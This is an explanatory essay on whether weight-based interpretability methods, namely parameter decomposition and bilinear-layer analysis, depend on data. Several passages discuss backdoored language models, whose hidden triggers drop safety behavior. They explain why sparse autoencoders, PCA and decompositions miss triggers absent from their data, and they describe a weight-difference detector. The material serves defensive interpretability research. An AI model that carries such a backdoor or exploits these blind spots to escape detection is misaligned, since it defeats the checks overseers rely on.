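# Whether parameter decomposition and bilinear-layer analysis are independent of data

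## What would it mean for an analysis of weights to be independent of data?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Training sets these values, which then determine what the network computes. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by one or more matrices of weights, usually applies a nonlinear operation, and passes the result to the next layer, until the last layer produces the output. A run from input to output is called a forward pass, and the intermediate values are called activations. Activations depend on the input, but the trained weights are the same for every input.

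Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what algorithm a trained network implements. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) divides the field into activation-based work, which studies how a model responds to inputs, and weight-based work, which inspects the weights directly. Activation-based work has dominated in recent years. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a research post by the interpretability company Goodfire, likens activation-based work to studying a program through its runtime variables without opening the source code.

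Two families of methods start from the weights instead. Parameter decomposition, which researchers at Apollo Research and later Goodfire developed in 2025 and 2026, splits a network's weights into a sum of parts, in the hope that each part does one small job. The other family analyzes bilinear layers, whose algebraic form is simple enough that an eigendecomposition (a standard way of breaking a symmetric matrix into perpendicular directions) can reveal their structure. Both might provide evidence about a network that doesn't depend on observing its behavior on sample inputs. Whether they do depends a lot on what independence means and which step of the analysis is in question.

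Whether an analysis of weights is independent of data should be judged by what inputs it needs besides the weights. Training produced the weights from data, so anything computed from them reflects data too. Since this is true of every trained network, it doesn't distinguish one method from another.

### Splitting a weight matrix

A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. The simplest nonzero matrices have rank one and can be written as uvᵀ. Such a matrix multiplies the vector u by the number vᵀx, which is how far x points along the direction v. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices. In the parameter decomposition literature, a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix is called a subcomponent. A parameter component is a larger unit that may combine subcomponents from several layers. The parameter components sum to the network's weights.

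A matrix can be split exactly into a sum of other matrices in infinitely many ways, and it does not come with a preferred split. For example, the matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 1) is the sum of a piece with rows (10, 0) and (0, 0) and a piece with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). It is also the sum of a piece with rows (10, 2) and (0, 0) and a piece with rows (0, −2) and (0, 1). Choosing a split therefore requires a rule, which may or may not depend on data.

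One way to find out whether a piece of a network matters is to remove or shrink it, run the network again and see whether the output changes. This test, called ablation, needs an input to run on, so its result always concerns particular inputs.

Networks also appear to use superposition, which means that they represent more features (properties of the input) in a layer than the layer has dimensions. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. Features stored along nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other, but the interference is tolerable if few of them are active at once. A method that can return only as many pieces as there are dimensions will miss some of the features.

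### Why activation-based methods inherit the limits of their inputs

The sparse autoencoder, the best-known activation-based method for handling superposition, is a separate model that researchers train on activations collected from many inputs. Training adjusts a large dictionary of directions v₁, v₂, … until each activation vector a is approximately f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …, with most coefficients f at zero. A direction enters the dictionary only if it helps reconstruct the sampled activations.

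Some limits follow from this without any experiment. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the sample. A feature that never occurs in the sample cannot be found either. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) apply this to backdoors, hidden trigger strings that make a model drop its safety behavior. They argue that a sparse autoencoder cannot find a backdoor feature unless a sizable fraction of the inputs in the training data contain the trigger.

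They also show the effect on principal component analysis, a simpler technique that finds the directions along which activations vary most. On one poisoned model, it separated triggered prompts from the rest when the sample contained 313 of them, but failed when the sample contained only 10.

The problem arises with ordinary behavior too. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on a small chat model, studied the "refusal direction", a direction in activation space tied to the model refusing requests. Sparse autoencoders trained on web text failed to reconstruct it in a sparse, interpretable way. The remedy was to train a new autoencoder on chat data, which works if one already knows that chat is the relevant domain.

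It is less clear how often dictionaries fail in this way. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested features for whether a question is answerable across several datasets, and found that the dictionaries did contain features that carried over, but the standard search failed to pick them out. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) are more pessimistic in *Retrieval is Enough*. They gave a language-model agent a searchable store of activations and the texts that produced them. The agent with this tool, which requires no training, outperformed agents equipped with sparse autoencoders. They write that their results suggest current training-based methods do not yet extract insights beyond their training data.

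Independence from data matters most to anyone who wants interpretability as a second source of evidence beside behavioral tests. Suppose a model with a backdoor passes a behavioral test because the test set doesn't contain the trigger. If an analyst then collects activations on the same inputs, the analysis will find nothing wrong either, so its agreement with the test adds very little evidence. *Weight Oracles* (2026) argues that activation-based methods cannot detect hidden behaviors unless one knows which inputs to probe. But the weights contain whatever mechanism responds to the trigger, even if nobody has ever typed it.

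### What the weight-centred papers claim

The plainest claim of independence from data is in the work on bilinear layers. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) cite open questions about how sparse autoencoders depend on data and how they behave out of distribution. In a fuller paper the same year, *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) say that they decompose the weights "without using inputs". They expect circuits drawn more directly from the weights to be more robust than those from methods that depend on an input dataset. But they concede that in deeper models they take the directions to be explained from sparse autoencoders, which do depend on an input dataset.

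Papers on parameter decomposition make a different claim, that the method finds a network's mechanisms. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) looks for individually simple components that sum to the original weights, with as few as possible needed to replicate the network's behavior "on its training distribution". It argues that components with these properties would deserve to be called mechanisms. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) keeps the same goal and also states it in terms of datapoints in the training set. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to a language model with 67 million parameters. It calls components with the right properties strong candidates for the "ground truth" mechanisms, and adds in a footnote that one would first have to accept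 that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

The parameter decomposition papers include data in their own definitions, so it would be wrong to say they promise to do without it. Readers are more likely to assume, mistakenly, that a method needs only weights because it decomposes weights.

### Three meanings of independence

An analysis is *weights-only* if one can compute it from the weights without any inputs, activations or statistics of either. This is a property of the procedure, so one can check it by reading the code.

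An analysis is *stable* if its result stays the same when the data change. A weights-only analysis is trivially stable because it uses no data, but an analysis that uses data can also be stable. Suppose an analyst cannot see the matrix W of a linear layer with d inputs, but can feed it vectors and record the outputs. Any d linearly independent input vectors determine W completely, so the analyst gets the same answer whichever such vectors they pick. If a network has one best set of mechanisms, many datasets might lead to it, so parameter decomposition could in principle be stable too. However, Bushnaq and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that a decomposition on a subset of the data would by design recover only the subcomponents relevant to that subset.

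Stability has to be tested empirically, with a control. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. In one large example, on Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30 percent of their features. Anyone who finds that two datasets give different components should therefore check how much the components differ between two runs on the same dataset.

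An analysis is *valid on every input* if its claims about the network hold even for inputs that nobody has sampled. A safety argument needs this kind of validity, and using only the weights does not guarantee it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to match nested brackets and then replaced parts of them with simpler substitutes. One substitution used no data. Where the model spread its attention over several earlier brackets, the simplified version put all of it on the highest-scoring one. The simplified model matched the original on both familiar and unfamiliar bracket structures, but not on nesting deeper than in the training data, where it did slightly better. An analyst relying on it would have overestimated how well the network generalizes.

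The same experiment included a simplification computed from 1,000 training sequences. With attention vectors cut to as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar structures, but its predictions differed considerably on new ones. Both kinds of simplification can mislead, but the data-dependent one failed sooner.

### The singular value decomposition as a baseline

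The singular value decomposition is the obvious weights-only way to split a matrix, and it shows what such a split leaves open. It writes

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the input directions v are perpendicular to one another and of length one, the output directions u likewise, and the singular values σ are non-negative and run from largest to smallest. No input enters anywhere. The full sum equals W, so it is also valid on every input. Keeping only the first k pieces even comes with a guarantee: for any x, the error is at most the next singular value times the length of x.

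The decomposition doesn't show which pieces matter for the inputs a layer actually receives. The invented matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 10 and 1, so by that measure the first piece is ten times as important as the second. But if the layer's actual inputs resemble (0.01, 5), the first piece contributes about 0.1 to the output and the second about 5. An analyst who keeps only the first piece stays within the guarantee but loses nearly all of the output.

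Averaged over inputs, the squared size of piece i's contribution is σᵢ² times the average of (vᵢ·x)². The first factor comes from the weights, but the second is a statistic of the activations. Ranking pieces by singular value alone gives the right order if inputs are spread evenly in all directions, so the ranking assumes something about the data that may be false. Even a large contribution at one layer may have no effect on the model's output, because later layers can suppress it.

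Superposition raises a separate difficulty. Suppose five features lie in a two-dimensional space at equal angles, like the corners of a regular pentagon. The matrix that maps features into this space splits naturally into five pieces, one per feature, but its singular value decomposition has only two. The two singular values are also equal, so the decomposition does not determine which two directions to return. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their 2026 method to a singular value decomposition with both defects repaired, because it allows more pieces than the rank of the matrix and picks out parts with similar effects downstream. But finding out what a piece does downstream requires running the network on inputs, which makes the analysis depend on data.

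Results on real models are mixed. Zhong and Raghunathan took the top singular vectors of the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's weights, then monitored for activations unusually aligned with them. Across nine setups, this flagged 93 to 100 percent of backdoor uses, with a false alarm rate below 1 percent. When they decomposed a model's own weights without subtracting a base model's, detection was perfect for some models and near random for others. Subtraction evidently helps a lot in identifying which directions matter. Even with subtraction, the method gets only its directions from weights alone. It learns which alignments are normal from a stream of ordinary conversations, so its detection still depends on data.

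### Four places where data can enter

That split verdict is typical, so a single label for a whole method tends to mislead. Goodfire describes reverse engineering as decomposing a network, describing the parts, and then validating the descriptions. Ranking the parts is a useful step to add, since a large matrix has hundreds of them and people look at the top few. Data can enter at any of these steps.

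*Defining* the components means deciding where one piece stops and the next begins. The singular value decomposition does this without data. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a spurious decomposition whose components are defined entirely by the training data. It has one component for each training input, which reproduces the network's output on that input alone, and a leftover component that makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition reconstructs every training output perfectly but reveals nothing about how the network works. Their method rules it out by requiring that the components not needed for a given input can be ablated in any combination.

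*Ranking* determines which components researchers examine. Ranking by singular value or eigenvalue requires only the weights, but ranking by average contribution or the effect of ablation requires inputs.

*Interpreting* a component means giving it a meaning, most often by collecting the inputs on which it is most active and looking for what they share. Interpretation can depend on data even when the component's definition does not. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies single weights, which are units chosen without using data. Yet its explanations describe the inputs on which a weight should be active, and its pipeline tests each explanation on data not used to generate it. The pooled score was 15 percent for the most interpretable sparse model and 0.4 percent for Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model.

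*Checking* means testing whether the components and their interpretations are right. An algebraic identity can confirm that the components sum to the weights, and a bound can sometimes cover every input of a given size. Nearly every other check, including whether an ablation leaves the output unchanged, requires someone to choose inputs. If those inputs come from the same pool as the behavioral tests, both will miss any trigger absent from that pool, even if the components were defined without data.

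## How do attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition define a component?

Both methods start from randomly initialized pieces and adjust them by gradient descent to minimize a loss, which adds up several measures of how the pieces fall short. The components are the pieces that result, so any input that appears in the loss is part of their definition.

### The attribution-based method

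Braun and colleagues treat all of a network's weights as one long vector θ*. Each parameter component P_c is a vector of the same length. The first term of the loss is smallest when the components sum to the network's weights:

faithfulness = Σ_i ( θ*[i] − Σ_c P_c[i] )²

Here i runs over the individual weights and c over the components.

The other terms depend on which components the network needs for a given input x. Trying every combination of ablations would take far too many forward passes, so the method estimates each component's influence from gradients. The gradient ∂f_o/∂θ[i] is the rate at which output o changes when weight i changes slightly. Multiplying it by the component's own value for that weight, and adding up over all weights, gives a rough estimate of how much the output would change if the component were gone. The attribution of a component is the root mean square of these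 estimates over the d outputs:

A_c(x) = √( (1/d) Σ_o ( Σ_i ∂f_o(x)/∂θ[i] · P_c[i] )² )

For example, if the network is a single matrix, f(x) = Wx, the formula reduces to the length of P_c x divided by √d. A component that reads from a direction perpendicular to x has an attribution of zero on that input, however large its weights are.

The gradient-based estimate can fail in deeper networks. Attention layers use a softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions. When one score is much larger than the rest, small changes to the scores barely affect the proportions, so the gradient is close to zero even if removing the component entirely would change the output a lot.

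The method next keeps the components with the largest attributions and drops the others. Let s_c(x) be 1 for a component that it keeps on input x and 0 for one that it drops. A second forward pass uses only the kept components, and the minimality loss measures how far its output is from the original:

minimality = D( f(x | θ*), f(x | Σ_c s_c(x) P_c) )

D is a measure of distance, such as the mean squared error. The method selects the highest attributions across a batch, a group of inputs processed together, so one input can have several active components and another none. In the smallest experiment, a batch had 2,048 inputs and the method kept the 432 highest attributions, an average of about 0.21 per input.

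The last term favors simple components:

simplicity = Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l Σ_m |λ_c,l,m|^p

The λ's are the singular values of the part of component c that lies in layer l. The inner sum is a power of the Schatten norm, and it is a smooth substitute for the rank of a matrix. When p is below 1, spreading the same total over several singular values gives a larger sum than concentrating it in one, so the term pushes components towards low rank and few layers. In two of the three main toy experiments, the researchers also trained some of the hidden activations to match the original network's, because otherwise a different computation could produce the same outputs.

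The reason for combining these terms is the minimum description length principle, that the best account of something is the shortest. Braun and colleagues propose to define a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest total description of its behavior per data point over the training dataset. With C components, identifying an active one takes log₂C bits, and specifying its strength takes α more bits per unit of rank.

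Merging two rank-one pieces into one component saves log₂C bits on every input that needs both, because a single index then identifies both. It wastes α bits on every input that needs only one of them. Whether the two pieces belong in one component therefore depends on how often they are active together across the inputs, so the paper's definition of minimality is literally relative to the network's training distribution.

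### The stochastic method

The attribution-based method was hard to use because each component took as much memory as the whole network. It also required choosing close to the right number of components to keep, which nobody would know for a realistic model. In June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced both the attributions and the top-k selection.

Their method splits each weight matrix W into rank-one subcomponents:

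W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

The number of subcomponents can exceed the rank of the matrix, which leaves room for superposition. A faithfulness loss again pushes the subcomponents to sum to the original weights. The simplicity term is no longer necessary because each subcomponent has rank one and lies in a single layer. Subcomponents that are active on the same inputs can later be grouped into a larger parameter component. In the toy models, the researchers could identify these groups by eye, and they left a general clustering procedure to future work.

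Instead of using attributions, the method trains a causal importance function alongside the subcomponents. Each subcomponent has its own very small network, whose only input is the number v_c·a(x). This number measures how far the layer's incoming activation a(x) points along the direction the subcomponent reads from. The network returns the causal importance g_c(x), a value from 0 to 1. A 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay at full strength on this input, and a 0 means that any amount of it can be removed.

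Training tests these predictions with random ablations. For each subcomponent it draws a random number r_c between 0 and 1 and multiplies the subcomponent by

m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) · r_c

This multiplier, called a mask, always lies between the importance value and 1. A subcomponent with importance 0.2 ends up somewhere between 20 percent and full strength, while one with importance 1 stays as it is. The reconstruction loss compares the output of the masked network with the original output on the same input:

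reconstruction = average over draws of D( f(x | masked weights), f(x | W) )

A second version of this loss masks one layer at a time, which makes training less noisy.

The masks are random in order to detect subcomponents that cancel each other. Suppose two subcomponents both affect the output strongly, but in opposite directions. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, so they would seem unimportant if a test only ever deleted both. Random masks will eventually remove much of one and little of the other, which changes the output. Braun and colleagues had already required that one be able to ablate inactive components partially and in any combination without changing the output, but checking this directly took too much computation, so they used gradients to approximate it.

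The reconstruction loss alone has a trivial solution, in which every importance value is 1 and nothing is ever ablated. A final term prevents this by penalizing the importance values themselves:

importance = Σ_c |g_c(x)|^p

with the sum running over the subcomponents of all layers. A coefficient sets its weight against the other terms. Bushnaq and colleagues remark that in an idealized setting, without batch noise or rounding and with unused mechanisms that have no effect at all on the output, any coefficient above zero would do. In practice they had to choose it, but found it much more forgiving than the number of components to keep.

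They give two further reasons for the improvement. First, under top-k selection, a component that the method drops on some input gets no training signal from that input, so a wrong choice is hard to correct. Random masks nearly always leave a subcomponent partly on, so it still gets a signal. Second, the old simplicity term shrank the components' weights, which worked against the requirement that they sum to the original model's weights. According to the 2026 paper by Bushnaq and colleagues, the stochastic method still lacked adversarially chosen ablations and a loss that encourages computational simplicity, and its successor added both.

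### Which terms contain inputs

| Method | Term | Contains inputs? | How they enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based | Faithfulness | No | – |
| Attribution-based | Attribution and top-k selection | Yes | Gradients at each input, then a ranking across the batch |
| Attribution-based | Minimality | Yes | Comparison of outputs on each input |
| Attribution-based | Simplicity | Yes | The norm comes from the weights, but counts only on inputs where the component is active |
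| Stochastic | Faithfulness | No | – |
| Stochastic | Reconstruction, whole network and by layer | Yes | Comparison of outputs on each input |
| Stochastic | Importance | Yes | Importance values are functions of the input |

Faithfulness is the only term in either method that depends on the weights alone, and it is very easy to satisfy. One component equal to the whole network, with all the others at zero, satisfies it perfectly. So does any set of vectors plus a leftover that makes up the difference, as in the spurious decomposition described earlier. The stochastic method also requires the pieces to have rank one, which narrows the choice but still leaves infinitely many decompositions. The terms that depend on inputs select one decomposition from these.

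The simplicity term depends indirectly on the inputs. A component's Schatten norm is a property of its weights, but because of the factor s_c(x), the component's average penalty over a dataset is that norm multiplied by the fraction of inputs on which it is active. The penalty therefore ranges from zero for a component that no input activates to the full norm for one that is active on every input.

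For parts of the network that the decomposition data never activate, the only constraint is that the components sum to the original weights. Braun and colleagues note that the components will ignore directions along which there are no activations. The weights behind a backdoor trigger must still be somewhere in the sum, but if no decomposition input contains the trigger, neither loss encourages separating those weights into their own component.

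### The toy networks

In both papers, the researchers tested their method on small networks whose correct decomposition they thought they knew. They decomposed each network using data from the same artificial distribution as its training data.

The first network is a standard toy model of superposition. It squeezes an input through a narrow layer and tries to reconstruct it:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

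where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. One version has 5 input features and 2 dimensions in the middle, and another has 40 features and 10 dimensions. Each feature is zero with probability 0.95 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. In the small version, training typically arranges the five columns of W as a regular pentagon, like the one in the earlier example, and the researchers expected one component per column.

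The attribution-based method found components that pointed in nearly the same directions as the columns. The average cosine similarity between a column and its best-matching component was 0.998 in the small version and 0.996 in the large one, where 1 means an identical direction. But the components were only 89 and 94 percent as long as the columns. The method was also brittle on the small version, and worked there only after the researchers took the attributions from the decomposed model instead of the original. The stochastic method reached a cosine similarity of 1.000 in both versions, with lengths within about 1 percent of the columns', and needed less tuning.

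Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, between the two halves of the network. This tests for feature splitting, the tendency of sparse autoencoders with larger dictionaries to return more and finer features. In the small version, five features pass through a 2×2 identity matrix, so a method that only mirrored the structure of the data might split the matrix into five pieces. The stochastic method used two of its 20 available subcomponents. The attribution-based method failed on this network.

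Five pieces would be worse than two. Let w₁ to w₅ be unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. The five matrices 0.4·w_c w_cᵀ sum exactly to the identity, so they satisfy faithfulness. But for an input along w₁, the first matrix returns only 0.4 of the vector. The other four supply the remaining 0.6, so ablating all four would change the output. Two perpendicular pieces are enough for every input. The sum constraint prevents the method from scaling up the first of the five matrices until it suffices alone. The data terms favor some decompositions over others, but only among those that sum to the weights.

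The second network must compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 features with only 50 neurons. Each feature is nonzero with probability 0.01, and then uniform between −1 and 1. An input matrix W_in leads into the neurons and an output matrix W_out leads out of them. The attribution-based method started with 130 components and found ones that each compute the function for one feature. Ablating a random half of the components usually raised the error only a little if the active features' components were spared, but raised it a lot if they were included. The exceptions came from components that also computed part of a second feature's function.

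The stochastic method split W_in into 100 subcomponents, one per feature, which matched the attribution-based result. The attribution-based method had divided W_out into about 100 feature-specific parts, but the stochastic method split it into 50 subcomponents that were active together on nearly every input. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these as one large component of rank 50.

The third type of network does the same task with its neurons spread over several layers. In a network with two layers of 25 neurons each, the attribution-based method again found components that matched single features across both layers, but more components covered two features than before. The stochastic method found the expected structure in that network and in a three-layer network with 102 features and 51 neurons, which the attribution-based method couldn't handle. The stochastic method's results on these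 deeper networks varied with the random starting values. In the two-layer network, its subcomponents' contributions were also slightly but systematically too large, and the researchers did not know why.

### What makes the recovered parts the "ground truth"

The "ground truth" for the superposition model depends on its sparse input distribution as well as its weights. Braun and colleagues justify the expected answer by noting that a typical nonempty input has only one active feature. Replacing W with that feature's column therefore gives almost the same output, which makes each column a reasonable candidate for a mechanism. If all five features were active in every input, every column of the same W would be necessary every time, and this reason for treating the columns as separate mechanisms would no longer apply.

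This isn't arbitrary, because training on sparse inputs produced the pentagon. But when the decomposition data match the training data, the experiment can't separate their contributions to the answer.

To get one component per feature, the attribution-based method also depended on knowing the sparsity of the data in advance, because the number of components to keep per input is a setting. With 100 features that are each active with probability 0.01, an average input has one active feature, and Braun and colleagues call a value close to that the natural choice. They used 1.28 so that a batch would rarely contain more active features than the number of components kept. With the extra components, the computation for some features spread over several components. When they lowered the value to 1, more components represented two complete features.

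Even in a toy model, the correct decomposition can be uncertain, as the disagreement about W_out shows. Bushnaq and colleagues say they were originally unsure whether W_out contained one mechanism per feature or a single mechanism. They now prefer the single mechanism, and attribute the earlier result of one per feature to a poor choice of how many components to keep. Their reasons are that the new decomposition reconstructs the network's computations more cleanly, that its weights shrink less, and that it fits a theoretical framework they had not yet published. These are decent reasons, but none of them is a comparison with a known answer. Their new method also split W_out into roughly one subcomponent per feature when they set the importance coefficient too high. They recognized that setting as wrong because the importance values fell well below 1 and the reconstruction losses were high.

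In one experiment, the correct components were known because the researchers wrote the weights by hand. The network approximates four trigonometric functions with ten neurons each, and a separate input switch turns each function on with probability 0.05. The attribution-based method did worse here than on most of the trained networks. Braun and colleagues present a run that they describe as cherry-picked from many. In that run, most of each component's weights belonged to one function, but some components had nonzero weights where the network has none, and some weights ended up in the wrong component. They suspect that hand-written networks are harder for the method than trained ones. That may be true, but the cleanest results still come from networks whose mechanisms the researchers inferred.

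I would not dismiss the toy results on this account.

Neither loss includes a list of features or information about which columns belong together, yet the stochastic method recovered the expected directions almost exactly. The results are good evidence that the optimization can reach the decomposition its loss favors. They are weaker evidence about networks whose structure nobody knows beforehand. When Goodfire released the method, it acknowledged that it had tested it only on models "where we know what to look for".

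### Small transformers and GPT-2

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) extended the stochastic method to transformers, the architecture behind language models. In a transformer, a word's importance can depend on the words around it, so they added a small attention layer to the causal importance function to let it use information from the whole sequence.

The first test of the decomposition used a two-layer toy transformer. The model reads a sequence of 64 random tokens (the units into which a model divides text). A special marker appears once at a random position and again at the end, and the model must predict the token that followed the first marker. This takes two steps, together called an induction head. The first layer records which token came before each position, and the second uses that record to find the right token. The decomposition recovered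 both steps. Five of the six attention matrices it examined needed only one subcomponent each, and the sixth, which carries the identity of the token to copy, needed 11.

The decomposed model's final predictions were nearly identical to the original's, but its first-layer attention pattern was noticeably different. The loss included only the prediction at the last position, so attention that didn't affect that prediction could probably change without increasing the loss.

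Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, using two sentences as data, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The model correctly predicts the last word of both. They found 96 active subcomponents. Two in the first layer's MLP (the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately) were active only on parts of Bryant's name, and one only on "Woods". Suppressing the matching directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely but had little effect on a set of 100 unrelated facts. After the edit for Woods, the model could still name him when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

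The edits took place in the original network, so they are evidence that these directions matter for these facts. It is harder to say whether the facts are stored there, because earlier work that Christensen and Smith cite shows that one can edit a fact at a place where the network does not store it.

The experiment also exposed a problem with small datasets. With so few examples, the method can create a mechanism that GPT-2 doesn't have, by placing a few subcomponents in the last layer that write "golf" directly into the output and marking nearly everything else as unimportant. The faithfulness loss doesn't rule this out, because other subcomponents can cancel the invented ones in the sum. The result has few active parts and reproduces both sentences, but it doesn't show how GPT-2 works. Christensen and Smith countered this by adding losses that replace only a random subset of layers at a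 time, so that an invented mechanism has to work alongside the original weights. They add that larger datasets reduce the problem, since a shortcut for golf would cause errors on the other examples.

They acknowledge that decomposing over more data can explain a larger share of the model. The 96 subcomponents describe how GPT-2 processes two sentences. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) later trained parameter decompositions of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b on 2 billion tokens, using OpenWebText for GPT-2 and the Pile, a public text collection, for the other two. In such cases, the analyst substitutes available text for the "training distribution" in the definition of minimality.

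## What does the decomposition of a whole language model take from its data?

In a 2026 report, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model on the same data they had trained it on, so they did not need to substitute other text for the training distribution. They used adversarial parameter decomposition, which builds on stochastic parameter decomposition and was the first of these methods to decompose a whole language model.

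The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the table that converts between tokens and vectors. It was trained to predict the next token on an uncopyrighted subset of the Pile. The researchers decomposed all 24 weight matrices outside the token table, six per layer. Each of the decomposition's 400,000 training steps used 64 passages of 512 tokens, for a total of about 13 billion tokens. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, call this method and its two predecessors "full-data", because their datasets are meant to represent everything the model receives.

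The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents. At the end, 9,972 were "alive", meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. An average token position used about 205 of these live subcomponents, or 2 percent.

These counts describe how the model uses its weights on text from the Pile. In the second layer, for example, the 768 by 768 matrix that produces the queries, which help determine which tokens the model attends to, has only 15 living subcomponents. If the matrix has full rank, as trained matrices usually do, 15 rank-one subcomponents can't add up to it. The rest of the matrix must be in its other 497 subcomponents and in whatever the subcomponents leave over. According to the causal importance values, the model doesn't need the rest on nearly all Pile text, but the rest may still matter on other text.

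### The five losses

The part of a matrix that its subcomponents leave over is the remainder:

Δ = W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Adding the remainder to the rank-one pieces makes their sum equal the original weights exactly, by construction. The method fixes the remainder's causal importance at zero, so training has to make the remainder removable on every input. A separate loss keeps it small. Without these constraints, the remainder could hold complicated computations that the rank-one pieces fail to capture, because it can have any rank.

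| Loss | What it penalizes | How inputs enter |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder size | Squared size of the remainder | They don't |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in output under random ablations | Comparison of outputs on each text |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in output under deliberately damaging ablations | Comparison of outputs, and a search for damaging ablations on the same texts |
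| Importance | Needing many subcomponents for a token | Importance values depend on activations |
| Frequency | Needing the same subcomponent for many tokens | Counts of use across a batch |

Only the loss on the remainder depends on the weights alone. Its coefficient is also the easiest to set, since Bushnaq and colleagues report that it can be considerably too large without harm. The importance coefficient needs much more tuning. If it is too high, reconstruction is poor, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. They recommend judging a run's success mainly by the adversarial reconstruction loss and the number of active subcomponents per token. Both are measured on text, so the data also influence the choice of settings.

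According to Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, researchers can be confident they have found "real, computational structure" if the subcomponents sum to the original network, are simple, are important as rarely as possible, and still behave like the original model. The last two conditions can hold on one set of texts and fail on another.

### The network that predicts causal importance

In the 2025 stochastic method, each subcomponent had its own tiny network, which received a single number. The 2026 method uses one transformer for all subcomponents. For each token, it receives the 27,648 activations entering all 24 matrices and returns 38,912 importance values. The transformer has eight layers and is much wider than the language model being decomposed. Its published dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the language model.

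This transformer can also use later tokens in the passage, which the language model itself cannot do. This is reasonable because the model may compute something at one token that only affects its predictions several tokens later, so whether the computation was necessary depends on what follows.

A large network trained on the Pile determines which subcomponents count as necessary. On unfamiliar text, its predictions could be wrong even if the subcomponents were right. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that better architectures would predict importance more accurately even on familiar text.

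### The adversary chooses ablations, and the dataset supplies the inputs

As in the stochastic method, a subcomponent's mask lies between its causal importance g_c and 1, and a number r_c from 0 to 1 determines where. The stochastic loss draws r_c at random. For the adversarial loss, an optimizer adjusts the r values by gradient ascent to make the masked model's output as wrong as possible:

adversarial reconstruction = max over r of the average over texts x of D( f(x | W), f(x | masked weights) )

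Here D is the KL divergence, which measures how far the masked model's probabilities for the next token are from the original's.

Random masks can miss serious faults because the subcomponents' effects tend to cancel. In an invented case, 100 subcomponents have a predicted importance of zero. Fifty of them each add 1 to some output, and the other fifty each subtract 1. The total is 0 when all of them are present, and it usually stays within about 6 of 0 under random masks. An adversary that keeps the positive ones and removes the negative ones gets a total of 50. Bushnaq and colleagues could find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random when the decomposition was trained without an adversary.

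The adversarial search in this method covers only r. The optimizer can't change the texts x, which come from the Pile, so "adversarial" doesn't mean that someone has searched for inputs on which the decomposition fails.

Robustness to the adversary is different from robustness to new inputs. Suppose a layer receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and one of its subcomponents adds 10·x₂ to the output. If x₂ is zero throughout the decomposition data, the adversary cannot change the output by masking this subcomponent, so the loss is zero. On an input with x₂ = 1, however, removing the subcomponent changes the output by 10. The importance network would have to mark it as necessary there, although it was never necessary on the training data.

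When the adversary ablates part of an early layer, later layers may receive activations that no ordinary text produces. But the loss still compares the ablated model's output with the original model's output on a text from the dataset, so it tests whether the model's behavior on that text survives the ablation. A backdoor would remain untested unless the text contained its trigger or an ablation happened to reproduce the trigger's effect.

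The adversarial loss should make it possible to combine explanations of different texts. Suppose the model needs one set of subcomponents for text x₁ and another for text x₂. If the subcomponents that each text doesn't need are harmless on that text in any combination, a model that keeps both sets will still give the right output on both texts. In principle, researchers could build up from single texts to an account of the model's behavior across the whole distribution.

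Bushnaq and colleagues also have the more ambitious aim of predicting how a model's algorithm will perform on a different distribution from the one studied, which they say is hard with activation-based methods. Parameter decomposition may do better because its pieces are pieces of the network itself, but the adversarial loss does not test this.

### Why the adversary must reuse its choices

Requiring robustness to every mask would be too strict. In a network with superposition, circuits that aren't needed for a text still add a little interference. The total normally stays small because the contributions partly cancel, as in the example with 100 subcomponents. But an adversary that could choose any mask for each text would keep only the interference that pushes in one direction, and could then break even a decomposition that researchers would regard as correct.

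Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate a decomposition by giving each subcomponent the same r on every text in a batch. The masks can still differ between texts, because the importance values differ. The subcomponents that push the output up and down generally differ between texts too, so values of r that do damage through interference on one text generally won't do so on another. Values that do damage on many texts at once probably reflect a real fault in the decomposition.

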